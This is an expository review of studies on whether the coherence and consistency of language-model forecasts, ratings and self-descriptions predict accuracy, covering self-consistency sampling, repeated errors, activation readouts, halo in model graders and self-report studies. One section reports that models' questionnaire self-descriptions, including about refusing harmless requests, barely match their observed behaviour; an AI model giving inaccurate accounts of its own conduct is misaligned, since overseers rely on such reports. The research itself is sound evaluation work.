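A more serious problem is that the measure also depends on what the reviewer knows about the world. To see that Austria is an unlikely target, for example, the reviewer has to know something about Russia and Austria. If it were a good forecaster, it could ignore the relationships between forecasts, move each one partway toward its own estimate, and still improve every agent. The least accurate agents would improve most because their forecasts would change most. FutureSearch observed roughly this pattern, so its results don't show how much the reviewer relied on inconsistencies. One test would be to have the same reviewer revise each forecast without seeing the others. If the gains were equally large, they would have little to do with coherence.

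The top agent's result is also in some doubt because Claude Opus 5 has a reported training cutoff of May 2026, and the questions covered May and June. FutureSearch looked for signs that the model had learned the outcomes in training and found none, but it treats this result as more provisional than the others.

### General capability as a common cause

More capable models tend to be better at most things, including arithmetic, reasoning and forecasting. Capability could therefore make a model both coherent and accurate, even if its coherence were no better a sign of accurate forecasts than a good exam result. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of the correlation they found.

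If capability were the only link between the two measures and equally related to each, its correlation with each would have to be about 0.96 to explain all of the correlation that Andrews and Sarkar found, since 0.96 × 0.96 is roughly 0.92. A correlation that high is possible for a set of models that ranges from small open ones to the leading commercial ones. Intelligence varies much less among students at one university, which may be one reason why it explains so little of the link between coherence and accuracy in people.

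Paleka and colleagues provide a partial test. They compared their forecasters' Brier scores with the underlying models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. The correlation was 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions, well below the 0.92 and 0.71 for the best coherence check. If all the correlations cover the same forecasters, that check's correlation with accuracy after controlling for exam errors would be at least 0.88 on the platform questions and 0.65 on the news questions, whatever the relationship between the check and the exam. For the ten rules together, it would be at least a third on both sets of questions.

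Exam results alone therefore can't explain why more coherent models forecast better. But a multiple-choice exam is a rough measure of the abilities that forecasting requires, so controlling for exam results removes only part of the effect of any common cause of coherence and accurate forecasting. The best check was picked from ten, so its figures probably overstate the relationship.

Even if we could rule out capability as the explanation, a ranking of models would not show that any particular judgment tracks a property. Coherence could rank models perfectly by average accuracy even if, within each model, the forecasts that fit together were no more accurate than the ones that didn't. Someone choosing between two forecasting models before the outcomes are known can still reasonably prefer the more coherent one. But to interpret agreement among one model's ratings, we need to know whether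 coherence and accuracy go together within a single model.

### Different prompts for the same model

Caspar Oesterheld ran a preliminary experiment that comes closer to answering this. He wanted to know whether consistency could measure, and perhaps eventually help train, a model's competence in philosophy, where there is rarely an agreed answer to check against. The models scored critiques of conceptual arguments, which is closer than forecasting to rating questions for complexity. Oesterheld made 398 slightly reworded versions of critiques and measured how much each model's average score for a critique changed with the wording. A model could do well on this by giving every critique nearly the same score, so he divided the result by how much the model's scores varied across the dataset. He then compared this measure of inconsistency with how often each model ranked pairs of critiques incorrectly.

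Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and ranking errors was 0.38. Adding one extremely inconsistent model lowered it to 0.19. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent, so more capable models were not always more consistent.

Oesterheld considers his second test more important. He used one model, GPT-5 Nano, and varied its instructions, the examples in the prompt, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Across 116 combinations, the correlation was 0.24, which was unlikely to be due to chance and did not appear to be explained by differences in temperature. But when he repeated the test on an older model, Claude Haiku 3, with 105 combinations, the correlation was only 0.03.

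The second test bears more directly on tracking because it uses the same trained network, GPT-5 Nano, throughout. The model's size, training and general knowledge are the same under all 116 combinations, so they can't explain why it was both more consistent and more accurate under some of them. Users can also change the prompt themselves, whereas comparing models only helps them choose between models.

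A correlation of 0.24 is weak, as consistency accounts for only about 6% of the variation in accuracy. The real relationship may be stronger, because Oesterheld's estimates for each combination were very imprecise, and noise in two measures lowers the correlation between them. If half the variation in each measure was noise, the correlation without noise would be about 0.48. The difference between the two models may also be due to chance, since their 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0.06 to 0.40 for GPT-5 Nano and from −0.17 to 0.22 for Haiku 3. Anthropic has since retired Haiku 3, so Oesterheld can't collect more data on it.

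Even with the model kept the same, consistency and accuracy could have a common cause. Some prompts contained better instructions or more helpful examples than others, and a clear explanation of what makes a good critique could improve both. The test also compares averages over many critiques, so it doesn't show whether, under a single prompt, the critiques that GPT-5 Nano scores consistently are also the ones it scores correctly.

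## What stable answers to a repeated or reworded question show

Without an answer key, the most common way to check whether a model's answer is right is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This measures reliability directly, but how well it predicts accuracy depends on how often the model repeats its mistakes.

### Agreement as a measure of confidence

Repeated sampling began as a way to get better answers. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) summarizes the original method, self-consistency, in which a model works through a problem several times and a program returns the most common answer. The idea resembles Lewis's argument about witnesses, since different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes can lead to many. Researchers later began to use the share of answers that agree to estimate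 how likely the answer is to be right.

Counting identical answers works for multiple-choice questions, but "Paris" and "It was Paris" are the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy, a method from 2023, therefore starts by grouping answers that have the same meaning. In its simplest form, if pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Semantic entropy is 0 if ten answers all mean the same thing and about 1.61 if they split evenly among five meanings. The method treats higher entropy as a sign that an error is more likely.

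Researchers usually use AUROC to report how well such a score separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a score unrelated to correctness and 1 for a perfect score.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared agreement among a model's repeated answers with the confidence the model states when asked. They used 17 sets of questions and three open models that reason at length before answering. The table shows average AUROCs.

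| Score | Mathematics | Other STEM subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between 2 answers | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement among 8 answers | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over 8 answers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement and stated confidence, 2 answers | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Agreement and stated confidence, 8 answers | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Agreement among a model's answers helps predict whether they are correct. But two answers with stated confidence predicted correctness better than agreement among eight answers did, so stated confidence contains some information that agreement does not.

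The result also depends on what counts as the same answer. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.61 across 18 combinations of models and datasets. Changing how the method judges equivalence raised the average to 0.73.

A model that answers more consistently is not always more accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers, 50 for each question in each run, mostly from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of 2025. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model with about the same overall accuracy, reached 80% agreement in only 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those. Shuffling the options showed that some of the agreement came from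 a bias toward certain positions in the list.

### Errors that a model repeats

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, give an example of a repeated error. They asked a model three times which sport Masahito Noto plays, and it answered baseball every time, although he plays football.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted a model's error as self-consistent only if 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's single most likely answer. They compared models from two families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

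Estimates of how often models repeat their errors vary widely. Darshan and colleagues asked four small models trivia questions three times each. When a model got a question wrong every time, at least two of its answers matched in 16% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. In *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), most errors on a test of popular misconceptions persisted when the prompt changed, while errors on a medical test were more often random. A model will probably repeat a myth it has read many times, but it may have to guess when it has read nothing relevant.

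Zhang and colleagues tested stronger models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions from financial exams and company reports. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% were stable, with a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. The share was 48% on the easiest exam and 83% on calculations from financial tables.

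Right answers were consistent 92.5% of the time and wrong ones 60.2%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. By Bayes' rule, consistency raised the probability that an answer was right only from 91% to 94%. Inconsistency was much more informative. It occurred with 7.5% of right answers and 39.8% of wrong ones, a ratio of 5.3 in favor of an error, and it lowered the probability that the model's original answer was right to 66%.

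### Which methods miss repeated errors

Tan and colleagues tested several methods of detecting errors on four models and two datasets. The table shows the range of AUROCs for each method.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the words in the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
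| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, with a second model's internal activity | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The result in the first row follows partly from the definition of a self-consistent error. If an error counts as self-consistent only when all the answers agree, a method that relies on disagreement can't detect it. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary. Darshan and colleagues point out this circularity in their own results, where agreement among answers also did about as well as chance on repeated errors.

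The other rows are better evidence that repeated errors resemble right answers, because those methods don't compare repeated answers. Darshan and colleagues ran a similar test on two diffusion models, which write a text by refining all of it in steps. They tried to detect errors using only the steps of a single run. Repeated errors were harder to detect than other errors in all six comparisons, though the difference was statistically significant in only four. The AUROC for repeated errors was between 0.60 and 0.79, so detection was still better than chance.

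A second model can help reveal consistent errors if it makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Zhang and colleagues found more overlap between their two stronger models, which were both wrong on 282 of 4,264 items, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent. That comparison exaggerates the models' shared tendency to err, because difficult questions lead to errors in any model. A mistake in the answer key would also make both models look consistently wrong. Ding used a stricter comparison and still found that GPT models shared more wrong answers than expected with two of three Claude models.

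Questions that nobody can answer are especially difficult for these methods. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) tested three models on 500 such questions, using agreement, word probabilities and ratings by model judges. The best method of each kind had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.59. The models often made up an answer and repeated it confidently, and a judge model that is also without the answer can't easily detect the error. Someone who used the stability of a model's answers to rate how uncertain a question is could therefore conclude that some unanswerable questions are settled.

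### Using one concept twice

Asking a model to define a concept and then use it is a harder test than repeating a question. A person who can correctly explain what a haiku is can usually recognize one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of language models. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct.

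The models often failed to apply concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. They also got a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example wrong, which was reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

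The researchers also measured incoherence separately from correctness. They asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a new session whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 2%, but DeepSeek-R1 still failed 52% of the editing tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself about 30% of the time but failed only 29% of the editing tasks, the lowest rate of the seven models. A model can be consistent but wrong if it applies the same mistaken version of a concept when it writes an example and when it checks one.

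*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended this approach to 10 models, 491 concepts and 12 tests. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then has to answer it. More consistent models repeated more medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed as errors, even after the researchers controlled for the models' scores on a medical exam. An increase of 0.1 in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

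This is the opposite of the relationship that Andrews and Sarkar found for forecasts, but it is weak evidence that consistency causes mistakes. The relationship held only between models. Within a model, the concepts it used most consistently were not clearly more or less prone to mistakes, so the comparison depends largely on ten models that differ in many other ways. Much of the relationship also came from a single test, which measures whether a model will give an answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorse it. A high score on that test is not obviously a good sign, since incomplete advice was one of the medical mistakes. A model that tends to answer "yes" will also approve its own work more often, and the researchers could not fully separate this tendency from consistent use of a concept.

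### What a contradiction proves

If a model answers "yes" when asked whether a claim is true and "yes" when asked whether it is false, at least one answer is wrong. But the contradiction doesn't show which one, or whether the model lacks the information to answer correctly.

Suppose a model answers 90% of plain questions correctly but guesses when a question is negated. It will contradict itself on half the pairs, as often as a model that guesses on both versions, so the rate of contradiction can't distinguish the two. Yet the first model's answers to the plain questions are right 90% of the time, whether or not its answers to the negated versions agree with them.

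*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for the missing information inside models. The researchers asked open models whether a proposed answer was correct and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally, just before the verdict. Using an answer key, they found the direction in which the activations for right and wrong answers differed on average. They used a new answer's position along this direction as a readout of the model's assessment, and it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.82.

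When the researchers instead asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the readout and the models' stated verdicts both became much less accurate. The researchers compared activations for the same proposed answer under different instructions. The differences were mostly in a few directions, typically about eight, which seemed to reflect how the model had to express its verdict. Removing these directions from the readout restored most of its accuracy, even under instructions not used to find them.

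| Instruction | Stated verdict | Original readout | Corrected readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" means correct | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| "False" means correct | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| "0" means correct | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

In a further test, the researchers examined cases where a model's verdicts on the plain and negated questions contradicted each other. They fitted a readout to the model's own verdicts on the plain question and applied it to the model's activations on the negated one. The readout recovered the plain verdict with an AUROC of 0.95, so the model apparently still represented its original assessment even when its answer expressed the opposite.

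The models probably used the information that researchers read from their activations, because pushing the activations along the readout's direction shifted the verdicts as expected. Being able to read the information would not have shown this by itself. But the study covered only two-way judgments by models with up to 32 billion parameters. The corrected readout was also far from perfect, so the models' assessments were often wrong even when researchers could recover them. Anyone who sees only the stated verdicts still gets answers that track correctness poorly when the instruction is negated.

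Sometimes the contradiction comes from how researchers score the answers. An English speaker who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no". Huang, Lu and Cai studied this in *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), using eight models, six languages and up to 105 short stories about moral choices. They collected 1.1 million replies, many of them full sentences that had to begin with "yes" or "no". They scored the first word by a fixed rule that treats "yes" to "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" as meaning that it was wrong. A model judge separately read the whole sentence.

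The reading from a reply's first word conflicted with the reading from its sentences in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions. Across stories, first-word scores had a median correlation of 0.67 with scores from the sentences in the same replies. But the sentence scores correlated at 0.94 with scores from replies in which the models could answer freely. The models still ranked the stories in much the same way, but the meaning of "yes" had changed. In English, "yes" nearly always affirmed the term in the question after "Don't you think", but usually confirmed the negative after "Do you not agree".

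The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, one of the eight models in the study, but native readers agreed with its readings on 95.5% of a sample of 400 replies. People had previously rated how wrong the behavior in many of the stories was, which provided an external check. The correlation between these ratings and the first-word scores fell from 0.60 for plain questions to 0.25 for negative ones, while the correlation with the sentence scores stayed about the same. Someone who scored only the first word would have wrongly concluded that the models' moral judgments depended heavily on the form of the question.

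If a model rates 100 questions for complexity and later for simplicity, the questions it rates as more complex should get lower simplicity ratings. If they don't, at least one set of ratings is a poor measure. The model may still have assessed the questions well but used one of the scales backwards. Comparing each set with specialists' ratings could show whether one of them tracks complexity.

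## Ratings of several properties checked against outcomes

A question's complexity and uncertainty are hard to measure directly, but both should affect how often a model answers correctly. Researchers can have a model rate several properties at once, see how the ratings relate to each other, and check which of them predict the model's errors.

### Seven ratings of the same answer

Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, checked such ratings against outcomes for 12 models on 38 tasks, from naming chemical elements to Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. Each model rated seven things from 1 to 10 in the same reply as its answer. Four concerned competence: its effort, its understanding of the problem, its ability to solve it, and its confidence in the answer. Three concerned feelings: how pleasant the task was, whether it helped the model's goals,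 and how it affected the model's self-esteem. The researchers acknowledge that goals and self-esteem have no clear meaning for a language model.

They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that could explain the correlations among many ratings. For most of the larger models, it found two. The four competence ratings formed one factor, with effort running in the opposite direction from the other three, and the three ratings of feelings formed the other. Theories of human self-assessment predict this structure.

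The ratings were also reliable. They barely changed when the researchers asked four of the models for one rating per session instead of all seven together. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 for the competence ratings and from 0.75 to 0.96 for the ratings of feelings.

The two groups differed much more in how well they predicted errors. The table shows how much, on average across the 12 models, each rating improved predictions based only on the length of the question and the answer. The measure, McFadden's pseudo-R², is 0 for a prediction that uses only the overall error rate and 1 for a perfect one.

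| Rating | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| Ability | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| Confidence | 0.058 | 0.067 |
| Understanding | 0.041 | 0.056 |
| Goals | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Self-esteem | 0.014 | 0.030 |
| Pleasantness | 0.014 | 0.025 |

The ratings of feelings predicted little on the standard tasks and somewhat more on the hard ones. On both sets, each rating added almost nothing to a prediction that already used confidence. Yet the ratings agreed with each other, changed little between sessions and formed the factor that theory predicts. Someone who checked only agreement, stability and factor structure would have had about as much reason to trust the self-esteem ratings as the effort ratings.

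A stricter test of stability did give some warning. When the researchers replaced the numbers with phrases such as "to a moderate extent", agreement with the original ratings fell to 0.55 to 0.61 for self-esteem, compared with 0.78 to 0.95 for confidence.

Prediction didn't require an orderly set of factors either. The smallest models had only one factor, as if every rating expressed the same general impression. In one of them, the reasoning version of Qwen 3 4B, ratings of pleasantness and self-esteem separated right from wrong answers on the standard tasks almost as well as ratings of ability did, while ratings of effort barely separated them. The general impression evidently contained information about whether the answer was right, even though the model did not distinguish the properties it was rating.

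### How much the other ratings add to confidence

Researchers usually ask models only for their confidence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that using the best of seven ratings instead raised AUROC, which measures how well a score separates right from wrong answers, by an average of 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the kind of model and the difficulty of the tasks. However, they picked the best rating after seeing the results, which exaggerates the gain. The following table includes effort as a fixed alternative to confidence.

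| Type of task | Confidence | Effort | Best single rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.86 (ability) |
| Procedural knowledge | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.77 (effort) |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 (effort) |
| Causal reasoning | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.60 (understanding) |
| Tasks with one correct answer | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 (effort) |
| Tasks that call for subjective judgment | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 (effort) |

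Across the study's 17 overlapping categories, AUROC averaged 0.66 for confidence and 0.68 for effort. Effort did better on tasks that required several steps of reasoning. It did worse on factual recall, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't find it by trying harder.

Combining all seven ratings helped more, but only when a program learned from known outcomes how to use them. AUROC then rose by 0.05 to 0.17 over confidence alone. A simple average of the seven had an AUROC 0.07 to 0.12 lower than confidence alone. The average diluted the useful ratings with the others, so averaging ratings that agree with each other, which people often do in the hope of canceling out errors, did not help here.

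### What the effort ratings reflect

The effort ratings correlated only weakly with response length, at 0.14 on standard tasks and 0.10 on hard ones. Length is a rough measure of effort, especially for models that reason before they respond, but the result suggests that a rating can predict errors without measuring the property it is named for.

The difficulty of the question explains the ratings better than length does. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12 models, rate how hard each question would be for a typical language model and for a typical college graduate. It saw only the questions. When the researchers controlled for these two ratings instead of length, effort's contribution fell from 0.088 to 0.008 on standard tasks and from 0.083 to 0.006 on hard ones. Confidence kept a little more of its contribution, about 0.010 on both sets.

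Bhattacharyya and colleagues emphasize that most of the competence ratings still had some predictive value after this control. But the size of the drop suggests that a model's report on its own effort contains little that another model couldn't infer from the question. This weakens the case that models monitor their own work. It also suggests that ratings can reflect something about the questions themselves that makes models fail, which is encouraging for the earlier ratings of 100 questions for complexity and uncertainty.

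The ratings could still be tracking something quite superficial. On average, the models were right 4% of the time when asked how to pronounce Japanese characters and 94% of the time when asked to recognize a speaker's intent. A model that reported high effort whenever it saw Japanese characters would predict many errors without assessing the individual questions.

Suppose a test has two equally large tasks, and a model gets 90% of one right and 10% of the other. If it rates effort at 2 for every question in the first task and 8 for every question in the second, its ratings have an AUROC of 0.90 but don't help predict which questions within a task it will get wrong. In the study, competence ratings separated right from wrong answers better in domains where accuracy varied more from task to task (correlations of about 0.5), which is some evidence of this effect.

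The researchers also argue that effort ratings reflect more than the question because larger models, which are usually more capable, reported less effort on the same tasks. The correlation between effort and size was −0.45 on the standard tasks. But self-esteem ratings correlated even more strongly with size (−0.54), although they predicted few errors. Models of different sizes may just use the scales differently.

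Ratings were also useful when models gave them before answering. On the hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% of questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, 32% of the answers it gave were right. This rose to 35% if it first rated its confidence, 39% if it rated its expected effort, and about 42% if it rated confidence, effort and ability. Gemini 3 Flash stayed between 52% and 53% in all these conditions because it rarely declined questions it would have got wrong.

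### Rating the demands of a question

If a model can recognize what makes a question hard, its ratings should predict how well other models answer it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) introduced an evaluation method based on this idea. The method uses 18 rubrics for the demands a question can make, such as quantitative reasoning, knowledge of social science, or understanding what other people think. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, applied the rubrics to questions from existing benchmarks. According to *Scales++* (2025), GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to 5 on each rubric, depending on how much that ability contributes to answering the question.

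The researchers then trained separate programs, called assessors, to predict from these ratings whether a given model would answer a question correctly. According to a 2025 preprint of the study, the assessors predicted well on questions they had not seen, including questions from new tasks and benchmarks. New benchmarks are a harder test than new questions from a familiar benchmark, because on a familiar one an assessor could do well by learning which tasks a model usually fails.

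With the rubrics, researchers define each demand first and can then test whether it predicts success, which reverses the usual order of analysis. Zhou and colleagues describe earlier studies that started from correlations among models' benchmark scores and inferred the underlying abilities. One found three factors, interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modeling, while another found a single general factor.

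Accurate predictions show that the ratings together contain information about which questions models fail, but not that each scale measures the demand it is named for. The assessor learns from outcomes how to use the ratings, so it could still predict well if GPT-4o confused logical with quantitative reasoning or rated every question one point too high.

Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared GPT-4o's ratings with people's and had two other models apply the rubrics. They tested simpler schemes as well, including Bloom's Taxonomy and a single rating of general difficulty. If the 18 scales reflected only general difficulty, they should predict outcomes little better than that one rating.

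### Consistent self-descriptions that don't match behavior

Models do much worse when they describe their general habits. Juan Manuel Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using 300 questionnaire items about things language models often do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Earlier questionnaires used human personality traits, so a mismatch with behavior might have meant only that those traits didn't suit language models. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

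The answers were highly coherent. They formed five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Each had an internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) of at least 0.93, and nearly the same factors appeared in both halves of the data.

To see how the models behaved, Contreras gave each one 20 ordinary requests, five times each, for 2,500 responses in total. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on the same five traits. Three model judges rated all of them, except that no judge rated responses from its own company's models. The table shows how the three sources correlated across the 25 models.

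| Trait | Self-reports and people | Self-reports and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

On average, self-reports correlated with people's ratings at only 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in people's ratings can't explain this, because the ratings were reliable enough that accurate self-reports could have correlated with them at between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait. People's ratings were most reliable for guardedness, but models' self-reports of guardedness were, if anything, slightly negatively correlated with those ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people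 rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

Verbosity was a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is fairly high given the noise, although with only 25 models the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. But how verbose the models said they were correlated only weakly (0.12) with how many words they wrote.

Contreras could have found a warning sign in the models' own answers. On some items, a model rated how far it agreed with a description of itself, and on others it reported what it would do in a given situation. The two kinds of item ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07, even when they concerned the same tendency. The high internal consistency came from answers to very similar questions and disappeared when the format changed.

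### When model judges seem to confirm a self-report

When Contreras checked the questionnaire, self-reports of responsiveness, which covers how much a model adapts to and engages with the user, correlated with people's ratings at only 0.18. They correlated with the model judges' ratings at 0.53, with a confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.72. If Contreras had used only the model judges, many researchers would take this second correlation as good evidence that the self-reports were valid.

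Noise may explain part of the difference, because the judges rated all the responses and people rated only some of them. If the judges' ratings had no random error and people were rating the same thing with the reliability that Contreras estimated, the correlation with people's ratings should be about 0.36, which would account for roughly half of the gap.

The rest might come from something that models' self-descriptions share with the judges' ratings but not with people's. Contreras tested for this by asking whether a single common factor could produce all three correlations. Let a, h and j be the loadings of the self-reports, the people's ratings and the judges' ratings on that factor, none of them negative. The correlation between self-reports and people is then ah, between self-reports and judges aj, and between people and judges hj. Multiplying the last two gives

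aj × hj = ahj².

Since j can't be greater than 1, this product can't be greater than ah. The correlation between self-reports and people should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.32 from the unrounded figures, but the observed value is well below that, at 0.18. The formula for estimating loadings from three correlations would also give the judges a loading of about 1.3, which is impossible. Random error in people's ratings would not cause this violation on average, because it lowers h, which reduces both sides of the inequality by the same proportion.

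The result is inconclusive because there were only 25 models. When Contreras repeatedly resampled them, the 95% interval for the difference between the observed correlation and the minimum ran from −0.36 to 0.07, which includes zero, so a single factor remains possible. A direct test of whether self-reports of responsiveness correlated more strongly with the judges' ratings than with people's gave a p-value of 0.04, but responsiveness was one of five traits. Five independent tests would give at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23% of the time even if there were no real differences.

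Even a clear violation would show only that one factor is not enough, not what the other factors are. The usual surface cues don't seem to explain the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings, which rose from 0.53 to 0.67 after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. The judges did rely heavily on length when rating verbosity. Their verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. For responsiveness, one possible explanation is that training gives models a common idea of a helpful assistant, which shapes both how they describe themselves and what they rate highly as judges.

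### Halo in model raters

Sunkavalli tested 12 models for halo, the effect of a rater's overall impression on several scores. The models graded 977 Brazilian practice essays on five competencies.

Because good writers can do well on several competencies at once, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the grader's severity and the competency's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. Residuals correlate if, for example, a grader that scores an essay higher than predicted for grammar also tends to score it higher than predicted for argument. The average correlation was 0.264, and it ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the 12 models.

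It is unclear whether models show more halo than people do. Sunkavalli first applied the same measure to trained raters' scores for two sets of English essays and got between 0 and 0.07 for one set and 0.26 for the other. The models seemed to show more halo than the raters on average, but they had graded different essays on different scales. Sunkavalli then had models score the English essays on the same traits as the raters, and the models showed less halo.

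| Essays | Model graders (median) | Model graders (range) | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model showed more halo than the more affected of the two trained raters on either set. However, the second calculation fitted the people's and models' scores together, and that change alone raised the trained raters' figures from between 0 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59. A measure that depends so much on how it is calculated can't settle whether model graders show more halo than trained people. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, and there is currently no credible evidence that models show more.

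Six of the cheaper models graded 125 essays again, scoring each competency in a separate call. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with a drop in five of the six models. About half of the correlation therefore depended on giving the scores together, perhaps because the first score influenced the next ones. The rest could come from an impression that the model forms again each time it reads the essay, or from real relationships between the competencies. The experiment did not test whether the separate scores were more accurate, and random error that differs between calls could also lower the correlation without improving any score.

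In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied four judges that compare two models' answers to the same request. The judges rated the answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93. Correctness, completeness and style each had an internal consistency of about 0.90 or higher, so the usual reliability check did not reveal that the judges barely distinguished these three criteria.

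An earlier paper, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), analyzed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o and found a similar but less complete overlap. Correctness, completeness and style all had loadings of at least 0.80 on one factor, which the researchers called quality. But correctness also had a loading of 0.57 on a second factor, so GPT-4o separated it from style to some extent.

In the study by Feuer and colleagues, asking for one criterion at a time did not solve the problem. It changed the scores considerably but left the ranking of the models the same. The overlap among the five scores may partly be real, since a model that writes more correct answers may also write more complete and better-styled ones. The researchers could not test this because they had no outside measure of each criterion. Their results show that the five scores contain much less information than five independent scores would,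 but not how much of the overlap is due to the halo effect.

The judges were much less coherent in another respect. If a judge's overall verdict follows from its scores on the five criteria, those scores should largely predict the verdict. They left 26% of the variation unexplained in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, and about 90% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's when it judged without reasoning first. When the researchers converted the judgments into Elo-style ratings, which summarize many wins and losses in one number per model, the criteria explained over 99% of the variation in the overall ratings. This happened because the conversion removed most of the variation that the criteria failed to explain, not because the judges had become more consistent.

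### Why some ratings predicted outcomes and others did not

Coherence doesn't explain which ratings matched outcomes. The self-reports about habits were at least as coherent as the ratings of effort and confidence, yet most of them gave almost no information about how a model behaved. Any other explanation is an inference from a few studies that differ in many ways, since none of them changed one feature while keeping the rest the same.

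One plausible explanation is that the model has the relevant information for some properties but not others. A model that rates a question's difficulty can read the question, and its training text contains much about what people find difficult. A model that rates its own caution has to summarize its behavior across many conversations it can't see. Most of its training text was also written before it existed, so that text is a better guide to how assistants are supposed to behave than to how this one does.

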